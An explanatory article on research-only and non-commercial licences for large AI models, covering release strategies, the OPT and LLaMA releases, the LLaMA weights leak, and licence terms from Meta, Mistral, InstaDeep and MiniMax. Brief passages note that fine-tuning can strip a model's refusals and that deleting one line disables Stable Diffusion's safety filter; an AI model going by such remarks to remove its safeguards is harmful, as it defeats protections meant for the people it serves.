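# Research-only licences for large AI models: openness, misuse and scientific access

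## What a research-only release is

A research-only licence lets people use an AI model or a dataset for research and for little or nothing else. It most often rules out commercial use. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released two large language models under such terms, OPT-175B in 2022 and the first LLaMA in 2023, and other developers have since done something similar. A non-commercial licence is slightly broader, because it forbids use for commercial gain but may allow use by hobbyists as well as scientists. In practice the two overlap. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), for example, described that model's terms as a "noncommercial license focused on research use cases".

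### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

A language model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until it predicts text well. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from the code around them. Architecture code defines the structure that the weights fit into, training code produces the weights, and inference code runs the finished model. A developer can publish any of these and hold back the rest. The weights matter most because a competent programmer can write inference code, or have a chatbot write it, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

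Whoever has the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A user might fine-tune a model to answer questions about tax law, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, through small changes that standard tests often miss. Filters that are separate from the weights are even easier to remove. According to Seger and colleagues, deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

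A licence is the document in which the developer permits others to use the model's files, subject to conditions. These conditions bind users, but the software does not enforce them, so the weights run just as well for someone who ignores them.

No one can recall a model's weights once they are released. The weights of a large model are an ordinary file or set of files, usually under 256 gigabytes when Seger and colleagues wrote and sometimes over a terabyte now. Everyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. The developer can take down the original or publish a corrected version, but the old copies will still work, and a user who wants the flaw that the correction removes has good reason to keep one.

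### From closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged a developer's choices in six steps, from a system that nobody outside the organisation can access to one whose every part is public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from this scheme, but would have regulators run the tiers instead of developers. The table follows Solaiman's steps but separates gated downloads from ungated ones. An API (application programming interface) lets a user's own programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

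| Release | What outsiders get | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or a paper | Read about the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions, with time between them to study the risks | Depends on the stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted, through a website or app | A page or a chat window | Type requests and read the replies | Midjourney |
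| Hosted, through an API | A connection for their own programs | Send queries in bulk; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Gated download | The weights, after an application, an identity check or a click to accept terms | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model on their own machines | OPT-175B |
| Public download | The weights, with no gate | The same | The smaller OPT models |
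| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | Also examine the data and try to rebuild the model | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights and can monitor how people use the model and revoke their access. A developer who lets researchers download the weights gives up that control but allows much deeper study. Researchers can then examine the model's internals, alter it without limit, and rerun exactly the same version years later.

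A research-only release lets people download a model's weights, usually through a gate that admits only approved users. Solaiman calls such gates technically unreliable, because an approved user can lend a password, share a screen or send the weights to a colleague. Solaiman still counts them as a guardrail because they put up some obstacle to access.

Researchers who have permission to download a model still need the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates what is needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024. Even at reduced numerical precision, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding the servers that hold them. At the model's original precision, the processors cost more than $300,000. Many academic groups would have to rent machines or use an API, whatever the licence allowed.

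### Who, for what, and which parts

The single word "open" covers three decisions that a developer makes separately: who may obtain the model, what they may do with it, and which parts are public.

Meta put the same licence on all its OPT models but varied access to them. Anyone could download the smaller models, while only approved applicants could get the largest. For LLaMA, Meta published the inference code under a standard open-source licence but offered the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial work. Solaiman places BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together in 2022, at the fully open end because the project published its components. However, BLOOM's licence bans certain uses, so the model falls outside the stricter definition of open source described below.

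An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence says, so a research-only model with no gate is open-weight. A fully open release also includes the code and the training data, or a detailed account of the data, under terms that allow any use. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, makes much the same distinction, listing Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models as open weights, and EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo as open source. Few releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the stricter definition requires.

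Research-only terms also differ from a use restriction, which bans a particular purpose, such as military use or disinformation, for every user and permits everything else. A research-only licence permits only research, so it does not cover a bakery that wants a model to answer customers' emails.

### From GPT-2 to late 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. That version had 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). The larger ones followed in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion parameters. Meanwhile, Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied the model as OpenAI's partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language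 Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the non-commercial agreement that OpenAI drew up for such partners. It allowed internal research for approved purposes, forbade passing the model on, and asked for an update every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds.

The arrangement ended after nine months, when OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse and published the full GPT-2 model. By then OpenAI had less to protect, because students in Munich and at Brown University had separately replicated the model, and the Brown group had published its version.

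In May 2022, outsiders could use GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, through a paid API, but they could not download a model of that size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described OPT-175B, a copy of roughly equal size and ability, which Meta offered under a research-only licence, on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and the team had chosen not to apply the known remedies because it wanted a faithful replication. The team called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". On this account, the licence partly took the place of safeguards.

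LLaMA followed on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under non-commercial terms and with access granted case by case. People had more reason to want its weights than OPT's. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, so much cheaper machines could achieve that performance. Copies of the weights were on the public internet within about a week.

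Models that others built on LLaMA took on Meta's licence terms, so the choice of starting model affected what users could do with the result. In April 2023 OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, released a chat model built on LLaMA. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of the field, lists it under a limited non-commercial licence and lists a second version, built on Pythia, under the permissive Apache licence.

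Meta changed course that July with Llama 2, which was free for most commercial use. Fortune (2023) noted, though, that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, and that nobody could use the model to improve a rival language model. Research-only release had been Meta's policy for its main language models for a little over fourteen months. Mistral in France has since put research or non-commercial terms on some of its weights, and MiniMax in China has done the same with its M2.7 model.

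By late 2026, scientists have far more models to choose from than in 2022. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September, closed models take the first four places and open-weight models the next four, with the open-weight group about four months behind. Most of the recent entries in Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models are Chinese.

Commercial motives help to explain this supply. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model, making it available well beyond Moonshot's own machines. Moonshot would lose that advantage under a research-only licence, since a hosting company is a commercial user. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) began a week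 of fully open releases on 30 November 2026, aimed at people who want to study how models work.

### Why research-only terms are not open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the usual definition of open-source software. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions, and research-only terms break at least one outright. Condition six forbids a licence from restricting a program's use in any "field of endeavor", and business is the first example it gives. According to the commentary, the main aim is to prohibit "license traps that prevent open source from being used commercially". Condition five bars discrimination against persons or groups, which is hard to reconcile with a list of eligible institutions. Condition seven requires the rights to pass to everyone who receives a copy, with no further agreement to sign.

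In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. A research-only licence conflicts with this definition because it limits the purpose, and so does an application form, because users must ask for permission.

The AI definition also requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. The same test applies to weights offered on their own. A model can therefore fail because required components are missing, because its legal terms don't qualify, or both. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 passed when volunteers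 tried out the test. BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed. Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 were among the models that failed.

The rule excludes licences far looser than research-only ones. Llama 3's terms permit most businesses to use the model, but the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejects them under conditions five and six. The Initiative treats responsible use as a separate discussion, for regulators among others, and counts a clause that bans harmful purposes as a restriction like any other. The dispute is partly over the name. The Initiative's earlier statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objected to Meta calling Llama open source but did not question its wish to limit how people use the model.

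### The case for and the case against

Supporters of research-only terms argue that scientists cannot study a model adequately through an API. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that researchers without direct access to a model struggle to design ways of detecting and reducing its harms, which leaves the work to the few organisations that can already afford such models. A research-only licence gives researchers this access without giving competitors a finished product. Zhang and colleagues wanted the community to measure the model's limitations before wider commercial use. They also argued that sharing a model saves energy because other groups need not train their own, and put OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3. Meta also cited preventing misuse as a reason for the terms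 on both OPT-175B and LLaMA. Screening applicants and forbidding them to pass on the weights at least makes misuse harder for casual abusers.

Critics answer that such terms bind only people who intend to obey them. Seger and colleagues observe that breaches are hard to trace once a model is publicly available, and that someone who intends serious harm will hardly care about breaking a licence. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence expressly prohibited it. Meanwhile, the terms burden legitimate users. A start-up with a useful product has to negotiate or go elsewhere, and so may a hospital or a university spin-out that cannot tell whether its work still counts as research. The Open Source Initiative objects to having to ask at all, because it believes people should be able to decide how to use a technology without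 dealing with another party. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reported the Initiative's related complaint that Meta's list of banned purposes included controlled substances and critical infrastructure, fields in which a language model might do considerable good.

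## What the licences permit and forbid

Research-only terms vary considerably between developers, as four licences show. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) covers the OPT models. Mistral AI's Research License covers several models the French company has released since 2024. InstaDeep (2025), a British company best known for biological models, has an Open Model Licence, and MiniMax (2026) wrote a non-commercial licence for M2.7, a large language model meant mainly for programming and office work. All four let university scientists do non-commercial research free of charge. They differ on research inside companies, model outputs, and how a user can lose permission.

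| | OPT-175B | Mistral Research License | InstaDeep | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence tests | Purpose | Purpose, defined so as to exclude company staff at work | User and purpose | Purpose |
| Basic research in a company | Allowed if non-commercial | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outputs | Same limits as the model | Research only; Mistral claims no ownership | Non-commercial use only; InstaDeep claims ownership | No clause |
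| Passing on copies | Allowed, with the licence and a notice | The same, except for companies | No right granted | Allowed, with the notice |
| How permission ends | On breach, or whenever Meta gives notice | On breach, or if the user sues over the model | On breach or reasonable suspicion of it | No clause |
| Governing law | California | France | England and Wales | None named |

### Who may use a model, and for what

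Eligibility under the OPT licence depends only on purpose. Meta grants rights "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" to anyone who accepts the terms, personally or for an employer. The licence defines neither "commercial" nor "research". An oil company's scientists could therefore study why the model produces toxic text, provided they had no commercial aim. Meta chose among applicants for the largest model, but the licence does not list eligible institutions.

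Mistral defines the permitted purpose much more narrowly. The use must be personal, scientific or academic research, it must be non-profit, and it must not be "directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". Mistral's examples of excluded uses include any use by a company's employees or contractors in their daily tasks. Research is an industrial scientist's daily task, so a company can't run an experiment that a university could, even if both would publish the same paper. Mistral wrote this as a definition of purpose, but for people who work at companies, permission in effect depends on who the user is.

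InstaDeep's licence tests both the user and the purpose, and the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a drug company pays a university laboratory to run one of InstaDeep's models on the company's data. The university is a permitted user, because the licence's definition of a commercial entity expressly excludes education and research institutes. The project's purpose is not permitted, because the laboratory is working for a company that wants something to sell. Read literally, the licence could also withdraw the whole university's permission over one sponsored project, because an institute counts as non-commercial only if it is not "engaged in" commercial use of the models. InstaDeep probably didn't intend that, but a cautious university lawyer would have to consider it.

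InstaDeep's licence leaves it unclear whether a drug company's scientists may do basic biology with no product in view. Their work doesn't meet its definition of a commercial purpose, which requires an aim of profit, payment or a product for sale. It may not meet the definition of a non-commercial purpose either, which lists use on behalf of a non-commercial entity "and" uses without a commercial aim. The scientists have a licence if these are two separate kinds of permitted use, but not if both conditions must hold. The same ambiguity affects a hobbyist, who is not an institute, a charity or a government body.

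MiniMax's licence grants permission to "any person" and defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The word "primarily" leaves room for mixed motives, which Mistral's "directly or indirectly" excludes. But MiniMax's three examples of commercial use are broad: paid products or services that "utilize, incorporate, or rely on" the model, commercial use of an API to it, and commercial deployment of a fine-tuned version.

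Three of the four licences also restrict use. Meta bans military and nuclear purposes, biometric processing and surveillance, and its surveillance ban covers "any research or development". A criminologist who tested how well OPT-175B could sort intercepted messages would therefore breach the licence, even for academic work. MiniMax lists five banned purposes in an appendix, including support for the military and disinformation meant to cause harm. InstaDeep bans illegal, harmful and deceptive uses in general terms. Mistral's Research License has no such list.

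### Modified models, outputs and copies

Fine-tuning doesn't free a model from any of these licences. Mistral's licence lets people release modified versions on different terms, but those versions must still be limited to research. Meta and MiniMax also permit modification, but only for the purposes their licences allow. InstaDeep's licence grants the right to access, use and reproduce its models. The grant doesn't include modifying them, although the licence's restrictions refer to derivative works. A biologist who wants to fine-tune one of these models on a new species has to infer permission from that reference.

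Rules on outputs affect more people than rules on modification, since most users never modify a model but everyone who runs one gets text or data from it. Meta's restrictions extend to "any data produced by the Software". Mistral claims no ownership of outputs but restricts their use to research. A freelance journalist who used a Mistral research model to summarise documents for a paid article would therefore have no permission to use the summary, even though Mistral does not claim to own it. InstaDeep claims ownership of outputs as far as the law allows and limits their use in training other models, a restriction that matters most for datasets. MiniMax's licence does not mention outputs, which caused much of the dispute over M2.7.

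A user of OPT may pass on copies with the licence and an attribution notice, but may not sublicense. Mistral's terms are similar, and each recipient receives rights directly from Mistral. A company may not distribute the model at all, even free of charge. When an unofficial copy of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, patrickvonplaten (2024), in *Legal issue(s)*, told the uploaders to add the Research License "with gating" and a link to the original, or take the copy down. They added the licence. The request went further than the licence text, which requires a copy of the agreement and a notice but does not mention gating.

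All four developers restrict publication less than OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners. None of the licences gives the developer a right to see a paper before publication or forbids unflattering results. InstaDeep expressly lets users publish outputs for non-commercial purposes. Under the other licences, publishing a paper with sample outputs is ordinary research use for university researchers. Mistral also bars companies from distributing outputs in any medium, so a company laboratory could not print the model's answers in an article even if it had obtained them legitimately.

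OPT's users have the least protection against termination. Meta can end the licence at any time by sending notice, without giving a reason, so a three-year study could lose its licence partway through. Mistral can terminate its licence only after a breach, though the licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone for infringement over the model. If Mistral terminates, the user must delete every copy. InstaDeep calls its grant "irrevocable" but reserves the right to end it if it reasonably suspects a breach, after which the user must delete the models.

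### The dispute over MiniMax M2.7

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had won its following with permissive releases. According to CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades*, the company released M2 in October 2025 under the MIT licence, which is short, very permissive and long popular for software, and followed it with another open model, M2.5, in February 2026. MiniMax first offered M2.7 only as a hosted model, then released the weights on 11 April 2026.

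MiniMax changed its licence terms at the last moment. In a discussion on the company's Hugging Face page, a user linked to a licence that had been in the model's repository about six hours before release and called it "so much more reasonable". Another user replied that the earlier licence had apparently never taken effect. If so, it shows that MiniMax considered looser terms, but nobody has a right to rely on them.

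MiniMax labelled its licence "modified MIT", and the published text began much like the MIT licence. But where the MIT licence permits people to "sell" copies, MiniMax's version permitted them to "provide" copies, and only for non-commercial purposes. Commercial users needed written authorisation and had to display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7".

The first question in the discussion was whether someone needed permission to download the model and use it to write a commercial application. The user would be selling the application, not the model, but the definition of commercial use includes products that "rely on" the model, and an application written by M2.7 arguably does. At that stage the licence had no clause on personal use or programming to settle the question.

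Ryan Lee, who leads MiniMax's work with outside developers, wrote in reply that the company was looking for a balance between open-source values and "business sustainability", and that staff had disagreed over whether to release the weights at all. Lee called the licence "the best outcome I could get". Lee added that personal use was free and that companies should write in, since they would not necessarily have to pay. Lee conceded that "modified MIT" was a poor description, and had already changed it. Lee also warned that a mass backlash would help colleagues who had opposed the release to block the next one.

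In a post on X that a user copied into the discussion, Lee gave a more specific reason for the commercial restriction, saying that other companies were hosting MiniMax's models badly. Some compressed the weights too far, some used the wrong prompt format, and some substituted a different model without telling customers. People who tried these services concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre, and in Lee's words, "We get the reputational bill". Serious hosts also suffered, because customers could not tell them from the bad ones.

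Several users thought MiniMax should have used its trademark to address that problem. They argued that it could let only hosts that met a set standard of precision, speed and context length advertise the service as MiniMax, without restricting anyone else. Users also pointed out that Lee's assurances were not part of the licence, and that "no strings attached" was wrong even for personal use, because the licence required notices and banned five purposes. One wrote that the possibility of earning even "one cent" from a project made the model too risky to adopt.

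Users disagreed about the licence. In another discussion on MiniMax's page, one user accused the company of lying about open source, and another replied that M2.7 was a "multi-million dollar model given to you for free research". A third expected MiniMax to relent once adoption suffered, as Google had when it moved its Gemma models to a standard open-source licence. Someone later asked Lee to apply the newer MiniMax 3's licence to M2.7 so they could use M2.7 professionally.

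*Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that Lee first said running the model oneself to write code was "absolutely allowed and free", and that MiniMax then added a fifth clause to the licence. The clause permits use and modification of the model for personal purposes, including programming and building applications on one's own copy, and for non-commercial research or teaching by non-profits, academic institutions and researchers.

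The same blogger infers a broader commercial motive, because Chinese cloud companies had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions built on other developers' open-weight models, undercutting the developers' own APIs. Lee's stated concern was quality, but the two motives are compatible, since a ban on commercial use stops both cheap hosts and careless ones. The ban also lets MiniMax sell permission. Ollama, whose software runs models locally and in the cloud, obtained a commercial licence before offering M2.7 as a cloud service.

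After MiniMax's correction, the old label remained on NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), a page where developers can try the model on NVIDIA's servers. The page puts use of the model under NVIDIA's own Open Model License, but lists "Modified MIT License" as additional information and describes the model as ready for commercial use. NVIDIA may have its own agreement with MiniMax for the hosted copy, but a developer who read the page and then downloaded the weights elsewhere would still be badly misinformed about their licence. Meta's OPT had a similar problem in 2022, when Hugging Face listed the 30-billion-parameter version under the MIT licence. Staff corrected the entry after a user asked about it in the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

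### Five users under one licence

The table applies the revised M2.7 text to five people and organisations that might want the model, to show how much the fifth clause settled.

| User and use | Answer | How clear |
|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student runs experiments for a thesis | Allowed | Clear |
| A university spin-out builds a product on the model | Forbidden without written authorisation | Clear |
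| A non-profit hospital tests the model in a study, then uses it in routine care | The study is allowed; routine care is doubtful | Study clear, care unclear |
| A company laboratory uses the model and publishes a paper | Depends on why the company does the research | Unclear |
| A hobbyist writes a patch with the model and sends it to Linux | Writing it is allowed; later commercial use of the patch is doubtful | Writing clear, later use unclear |

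The licence permits the student's use because its fifth clause names academic institutions and researchers. A defence ministry grant could change that, since the appendix forbids support for "any military purpose".

The spin-out needs authorisation even if it has no customers yet, because the definition of commercial use depends on intention, not income. The founder's position was less certain before the company existed. The fifth clause lets people develop applications for personal purposes on their own copies, but it doesn't address someone building a prototype at home who hopes to sell it one day.

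MiniMax's licence leaves it unclear whether a non-profit hospital may use the model to draft discharge letters. The licence expressly permits non-profits to use the model for research and education, and treating patients is neither. But it also permits all non-commercial uses, and the hospital can argue that it drafts the letters to look after patients and not primarily to make money. However, the hospital charges for its services, and the licence's first example of commercial use is a service for a fee that relies on the model. That example fairly clearly rules out the same use by a for-profit hospital.

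The company laboratory could argue that it qualifies because the fifth clause refers to "researchers" without any condition about their employer. It would then have to show that the research was non-commercial. Companies publish papers for several reasons at once, such as to attract staff, advertise their competence and add to knowledge, and the text contains no test for deciding which is primary. Mistral's Research License would clearly exclude the laboratory.

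In the users' example, someone fixes a faulty graphics driver over a weekend with M2.7's help, and the fix enters Linux, the free operating system that runs on Android phones and most cloud servers. Companies then make money from machines that contain the fix. The users concluded that Linux would contain illegal code. They were arguing from the original text, and the fifth clause now plainly permits the weekend programming. The rest of their argument holds only if the fix is a "derivative work" of the model, which the licence does not settle. The users probably overstated the danger, because the companies would be running Linux and not M2.7, but the wording does not exclude their reading.

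The hobbyist would have real difficulty contributing code from a Mistral research model to Linux. Mistral explicitly limits outputs to research purposes, while Linux's licence lets every recipient use the code commercially. The hobbyist would be offering the project rights that Mistral had never granted.

### Mistral's changing terms

MiniMax tried to control hosting companies by banning all commercial use. Mistral used several other arrangements between 2024 and 2026 before it wrote a clause about hosting.

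Mistral AI's early models, such as Mistral 7B, carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In May 2024 the company released Codestral, a programming model, under a new Non-Production License, which allowed testing, research, evaluation and personal use, all outside production. Mistral AI (2024) explained that partners were building "high-margin products" with its models, which was good for users but "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". The announcement does not mention misuse. In *License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, mrfakename asked whether there were plans to switch to Apache, and a reply quoted the licence's limits and advised people to stay away from such models.

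That July, the Research License covered Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* notes that anyone could still use the model commercially through Mistral's paid API. Scientists could therefore study the weights for free, while companies still paid to use the model. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists Ministral 8B and Pixtral Large under the same research terms, alongside a longer list of models under the Apache licence.

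Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) permits any use, including sale, unless the user's company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the previous month. Users above that threshold have no rights under the licence. This reverses the usual result of research-only terms, because a spin-out below the threshold can sell products built on the model, while a scientist at a large drug company may not run it even out of curiosity. Many universities and hospitals also take in more than $20 million a month, and the licence does not make clear whether they count as companies.

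Mistral has gone back and forth on licensing. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, under plain Apache 2.0. By April 2026, Mistral was again using a modified MIT licence, this time for Medium 3.5, according to ConductAtlas.

The weights of Mistral Large 4 followed on 29 October 2026 under what the company calls its Ecosystem Open-Weight License. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and pass on the model, commercially or not. But firms that sell access to models as a service, directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for commercial use. This requirement applies if outsiders can reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have "meaningful control over the inputs", the settings or the training data. Internal use is free, as is selling software that has the model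 built into particular features, or merely forwarding requests to a copy that someone else runs.

This restriction covers the hosts that troubled MiniMax but not the spin-out, the hospital or the company laboratory. Cornelißen points out that the licence does not define when a customer's control becomes "meaningful", so a firm whose product lets customers type almost any prompt should check with Mistral first. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement only once a corporate group's revenue reaches $20 million. A small host could therefore offer Kimi K3 without a separate agreement but would need Mistral's permission to offer Large 4.

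Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and it plans to strengthen the model's safeguards over the coming months. The licence does not address this risk. Its one substantial restriction protects Mistral's business of selling access to the model.

### Licences that ban purposes and allow commerce

Unlike research-only licences, Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) allow commercial use but ban particular harmful uses. BLOOM's licence is the best-known early example for a language model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar one in August 2022. Developers call the freely reusable versions OpenRAIL.

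An attachment to the licence lists the banned uses, and a clause in the body requires anyone who passes on the model, or a model built from it, to impose the same bans on the next recipient. They can charge money and choose other terms, as long as they keep the bans. BLOOM's list includes giving medical advice, interpreting medical results, predicting that a person will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without labelling it as such.

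A RAIL and a research-only licence can therefore have opposite effects on the same user. The bakery that wants a model to answer customers' emails may use BLOOM if it tells them that a machine wrote the replies, but it may not use OPT-175B at all. A university hospital could study how well OPT-175B interprets laboratory results, since that is non-commercial research. Under BLOOM's terms, it could sell a billing assistant but could not use the model to interpret laboratory results. A research-only licence would forbid the billing assistant even though it is unlikely to hurt anyone, while a RAIL is meant to restrict the uses that might cause harm.

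The drawback of banning a list of purposes is that someone has to write the list in advance and others have to interpret it. "Medical advice" could describe a chatbot that diagnoses chest pain or one that reminds people to drink water in hot weather. Meta and MiniMax banned both commercial use and a list of purposes, so their users have to work out what counts as commercial as well as what counts as, say, surveillance or a military purpose.

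## How developers control who gets the weights

A licence sets conditions for people who already have a model. Developers who also want to choose who gets the weights use a gated download, which requires applicants to identify themselves and accept terms first. Some developers read each application, while others only record that the applicant clicked to accept the terms.

### From application to download

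Applicants typically fill in a form with their name, email address, employer or university, and purpose. The developer may check some of this. The applicant accepts the licence, and the developer sends a download link or unlocks the files on a hosting site. After that, the developer usually learns how people use the model only if they report back or publish.

Many developers rely on Hugging Face's gating feature. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic unless the developer changes the setting. A user logs in, agrees to share a username and email address with the developer, and gets the files at once. The developer can add questions about the user's company, country and purpose, or a checkbox promising non-commercial use, but under automatic approval nobody reads the answers before the user gets access. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same arrangement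 for datasets. Automatic approval still leaves a record that a particular account accepted the terms, which could help the developer in a dispute.

Under manual approval, the developer decides on each request. A careful reviewer can check that an email address belongs to a university and that the applicant works there. The applicant's intentions and formal qualifications are much harder to check. For example, Hugging Face's demonstration page, *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, requires a certificate from a course in research on human data. But the site's forms offer only tick boxes, menus and fields for text, dates and countries, so the developer would have to obtain the certificate some other way.

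| Gate | What the developer can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through, automatic approval | An account holder accepted the terms | Real name, employer, purpose |
| Form that a person reviews | Email address and affiliation, if the reviewer looks them up | Purpose, later conduct, who else can reach the files |
| Signed agreement with an institution, as for GPT-2 | A named institution accepted responsibility | The conduct of each member of staff |

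Manual review takes time, and its results can be hard to understand. *Hugging Face*, Meta's help page for Llama downloads, warns that review may take a few days. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had got the model through Meta's own site but not through Hugging Face. Someone replied that Meta's staff decide both and had happened to decide differently. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, another applicant, hallowheart, reported that Meta had refused access to its SAM 3 image models. The applicant claimed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, described a non-commercial robotics project, and asked whether Meta needed more information. These are single complaints, but they show how little an applicant may learn from a refusal.

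Careful review is also impractical for a popular model. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in Llama 2's first week. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 12,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 300 people. Hugging Face notes that a developer can use a script to accept requests that meet set conditions, so even "manual" approval doesn't have to involve a person.

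For each request, the developer can download the applicant's username, full name and email address, the decision, and the relevant dates. The developer can also withdraw access at any time without notice. This blocks further downloads, including those of later versions, but does not affect files the user already has. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, but a laboratory may well keep a large model on a shared server, where one person's approval in practice gives all users access.

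The hosting site can also block access to a model that its developer released openly. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe a 2022 case in which Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J on over 130 million posts from an extremist section of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Kilcher put the result on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first proposed to keep it online with more warnings and without the tools that let visitors run it in one click. Staff later blocked access completely, but this did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

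### LLaMA, from approved researchers to general release

In February 2023 Meta released the first LLaMA to applicants whose requests its staff had reviewed. Meta AI's announcement invited applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial research laboratories. According to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald, people gave Meta an email address and could download LLaMA after the company had vetted them.

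On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, a torrent link to the weights appeared on 4chan. A torrent lets people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so no central server holds the only copy. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone asked Meta to add the torrent to LLaMA's official code page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

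Shawn Presser, an independent researcher writing as shawwn (2023), described first-hand how the model spread. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files already downloaded and found the download link Meta had sent the leaker, which still worked for anyone who had it. Presser was running the model within about half an hour. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Within 90 minutes of starting work on a replacement, Presser had put a full copy on Cloudflare, a hosting service that did not charge for downloads, and changed a download script to use it.

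Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Delangue warned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asserted copyright in LLaMA, a claim whose legal basis is uncertain, and named Presser's repository. It also said that most of the copies other users had made of the repository infringed equally, so the next day GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. This removed a convenient way to download the weights, 18 days after the leak. However, the repository contained only the download script, and GitHub had no control over the torrent.

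Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process but said the company still believed its approach could "balance responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research releases.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because ordinary people still could not easily get it while any malicious person who looked for it could. This is a little too strong, since many people downloaded the leaked copy out of curiosity, as Presser did. But Meserole was right that the restrictions now affected only people who followed them, such as a cautious university researcher, who still had to apply and wait for Meta's decision.

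On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They accepted that access to a full model allows research that closed systems make harder, but argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how little protection it had. They also objected that LLaMA refused very few requests. For example, it would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT declined to do.

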